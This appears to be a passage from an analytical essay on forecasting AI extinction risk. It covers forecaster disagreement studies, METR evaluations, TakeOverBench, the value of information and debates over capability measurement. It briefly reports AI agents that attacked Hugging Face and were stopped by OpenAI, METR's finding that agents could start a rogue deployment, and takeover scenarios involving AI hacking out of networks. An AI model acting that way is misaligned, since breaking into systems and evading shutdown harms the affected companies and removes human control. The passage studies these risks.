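For both groups, an evaluation of dangerous abilities was about 1% as informative as the crystal ball. Ordinary milestones in ability were less than half as informative as that evaluation for the concerned group and uninformative for the typical sceptic. In 2023, the typical concerned participant gave the mathematics milestone a 10% chance, and the typical sceptic gave it 20%. AI systems have since solved several open problems, so something close to that milestone has probably happened. By the participants' own forecasts, this should hardly change their estimates of extinction risk.

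The METR question did more than any other to bring the two groups together. In a typical pair, the concerned participant's estimate was 22.9% and the sceptic's 0.2%. If METR found the abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them by the end of 2030, the gap would shrink to about 19. With a 22% chance of a positive finding, which is roughly the average of the pair's forecasts, the expected gap is

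0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, using their logarithmic measure, put the reduction at 5.35% of the disagreement. The entire reduction comes from the case in which the evaluation finds nothing.

Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, a likelihood ratio of about 10, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would raise or lower their estimates. Some thought it would mean that AI was advancing faster, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the abilities in time.

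METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. That would be a step towards this event, but starting such a deployment is easier than keeping it running while people try to shut it down.

The two groups mostly agreed on the ability that benchmarks are supposed to track. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If either group became certain that AI would reach this level, its estimate of catastrophe would rise by little more than a tenth. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans in every field, and evidence about ability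 could still help with that question.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years: 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

These results come from 22 people, and many of their answers were ten-minute judgements, so small differences between events mean little. Nobody asked participants how they would respond to several surprises at once, which could have a much larger effect than any single surprise. Sceptics' low estimates also limited the chance they could consistently give to a large increase. Someone whose estimate is 0.1%, for example, can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to its rising to 1% later.

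### Looking for more informative questions

The institute's second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether interviews could find better indicators. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named plausible events that would change that estimate and further events that would matter if the first ones occurred. These events formed a branching tree. The researchers turned them into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how much the answer to each would change their minds.

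They then compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The most informative event was AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, which was 6.3% as informative as the crystal ball. AI systems depriving many people of basic rights or access to their assets came second, at 3.6%. Revenue from deep learning scored 1.7%, higher than a question about a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation (0.27%), and the popular question about machines matching human intelligence (0.14%).

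The three factors help explain the difference. A large disaster with a poor response would show that the ability exists, that someone or something has used it harmfully, and that defences failed. A test score bears mainly on the first of these. The comparison is a little unfair to the popular questions, since nobody chose them for what they reveal about extinction. Eight people who doubted the risk also can't represent everyone. The experts, who were mostly worried, found questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI more informative than the superforecasters did.

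One of the informative questions is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power, for example by hacking or infiltrating important systems. The attack on Hugging Face came close, and OpenAI did stop the agents. The answer for this case depends on whether breaking into a company to pass a test counts as seeking power.

### Whether accurate forecasters are more worried

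If worried forecasters had a better record than unworried ones, that would be a reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk. The institute could check this with its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had known answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-run risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and as individuals, neither did better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

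The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the four outcomes, which were the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same advances probably led to all four, so the true ratio is much closer to the ratio for a single outcome, which is between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

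This gives some reason to trust the experts more on the first factor, but it provides little evidence about misuse, misalignment or defences, where the institute's other participants disagreed most. The lack of a correlation doesn't support the sceptics either, because many of the 38 questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, and skill at those may be unrelated to judging an unprecedented catastrophe.

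### Narayanan and Kapoor on deployment and institutions

Some critics think nobody should calculate such probabilities for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the numbers make speculation look more precise than it is. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction through AI has no past record or reliable theory to draw on, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one.

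*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later work by the same two writers, explains why they also expect benchmarks to reveal little about risk. A system's capability in a test is different from the power people give it. Companies and public bodies take years to adopt a technology, and they decide which tasks to hand over and what checks to keep. Misuse also depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so email filters and bank controls may stop more crime than limits on the model. In the formula, the second and third factors together matter most, and institutions can change both.

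Critics are right that a test score can't supply a probability of extinction, and the forecasting studies support their account of where the disagreement lies. But their argument about slow adoption applies poorly to AI companies' own use of their systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI, and no customer had to adopt them first. AI's abilities also determine what institutions have to withstand. Bank controls that stop an amateur may not stop one using a system that finds unknown software flaws, so nobody can judge the quality of defences without knowing what AI can do.

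Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make it possible to hold forecasters to account for their record on AI, and that they complement scenario planning and other methods. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and co-authored both of the institute's studies of disagreement. Accountability is a good argument for using probabilities in forecasts that come due within a few years. It helps much less with extinction, because forecasters' accuracy so far hasn't correlated with their views on that risk. Still, unreliable estimates don't justify complacency, since without a good estimate nobody can show that the risk is negligible.

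### Tying scores to takeover scenarios

TakeOverBench tries to connect benchmarks directly to the largest risks. It tracks scores on existing benchmarks rather than new ones of its own, and links them to scenarios in which AI systems take control from humans.

Linking benchmarks to the steps of a risk scenario is better than listing scores alone, because it makes people say which ability matters and for what. If a scenario requires an AI system to hack its way out of a company's network, a hacking test is relevant and a chemistry test is not. People who doubt the scenario can then dispute a particular step.

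But linking a score to a scenario doesn't show how likely the scenario is. In the 3% example, a display showing every dangerous ability at its maximum would justify an estimate of 6%, or 10% if the abilities had also come early. The risk also depends on what AI systems tend to do and how well people contain them. SaferAI's experts estimated how a score would change each factor in a cyberattack, but nobody has done this for a takeover, and there are no past takeovers to learn from. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so several rising scores on the display might be only one piece of evidence.

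Another worry is that companies will train their systems to do well on the benchmarks whose scores such a project displays. The project's defenders reply that companies can already do this because the benchmarks exist, and that many dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons, have little commercial value. This reply is convincing for a project that only collects scores, but it would be weaker for a new benchmark of an ability that companies want to sell, such as AI research.

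### When a result is worth having

The institute's measure of information counts every change of belief, whether or not anyone acts on it. But a result has value to a decision-maker only if at least one possible outcome would change their choice.

Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units and a precaution that would prevent it costs 2. At a risk of 3%, the expected loss is 3 units, so the precaution is worth taking. A test is then available that is equally likely to raise the risk estimate to 5.4% or lower it to 0.6%. After the bad result the precaution still makes sense, at a cost of 2. After the good result it doesn't, and the expected loss is 0.6. The average cost with the test is

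½ × 2 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3 units

compared with 2 without it, so the test is worth up to 0.7 units. If the precaution cost only 0.5 units, people should take it whatever the test finds, and if it cost 10, they should never take it. In both cases the test is worthless to them, even though it changes their estimate just as much.

A test is also less valuable when its result is easy to predict. If the good result still lowered the risk estimate to 0.6% but had only a 5% chance of occurring, the test's value would fall from 0.7 units to 0.07. This problem now affects many capability benchmarks, because people expect high scores soon after release.

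One way to test whether an evaluation can inform decisions is to ask a legislator or a company in advance what result would change their plans. People may not predict their own reactions well, but if they can't name any result, more precise measurement is unlikely to help them. Written thresholds make the link between results and decisions more definite. For example, OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra affected the safeguards more than the release, which people who think such a model should not be released at all will see as a failure.

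### Whether more measurement reduces risk

In 2026, people who work on AI safety debated on their forums whether measuring AI's general abilities does more good than harm. The critics' main example was METR's time-horizon graph. They argued that it is more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, since anyone who works with AI every day already has a fair idea of what it can do. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's trend and called AI agents' performance on long tasks the exponential curve to bet on.

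Critics also compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind. If AI companies treat time horizons as a schedule, measuring progress could speed it up. The critics added that when tests reveal a danger, the people with the power to respond often carry on as before.

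Defenders of measurement replied that companies have their own benchmarks and would know where to improve without public ones. Outsiders don't have that knowledge. Governments need a way to define the point at which a rule applies, and many policymakers doubt that AI will ever be important enough to regulate. A public record of scores gives them a reason to reconsider, and lets people who predicted rapid progress show they were right. METR's graph also can't have caused the years of growth it first described, because METR didn't publish it until March 2025.

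That last point answers only part of the criticism, since the graph could still have encouraged investment afterwards, though nobody has shown how much. A few investors have cited a trend, but that is weak evidence that they would have spent less without it, given how fast AI companies' revenue was growing. The evidence that public scores have led governments to act is also weak.

The two sides disagree less about which tests to build. The critics did not object to METR's work on whether humans can monitor what AI systems are doing. A company whose system does badly on such a test can change the system's training or limit where it is used. A longer time horizon doesn't indicate any particular precaution, and investors can act on it immediately.
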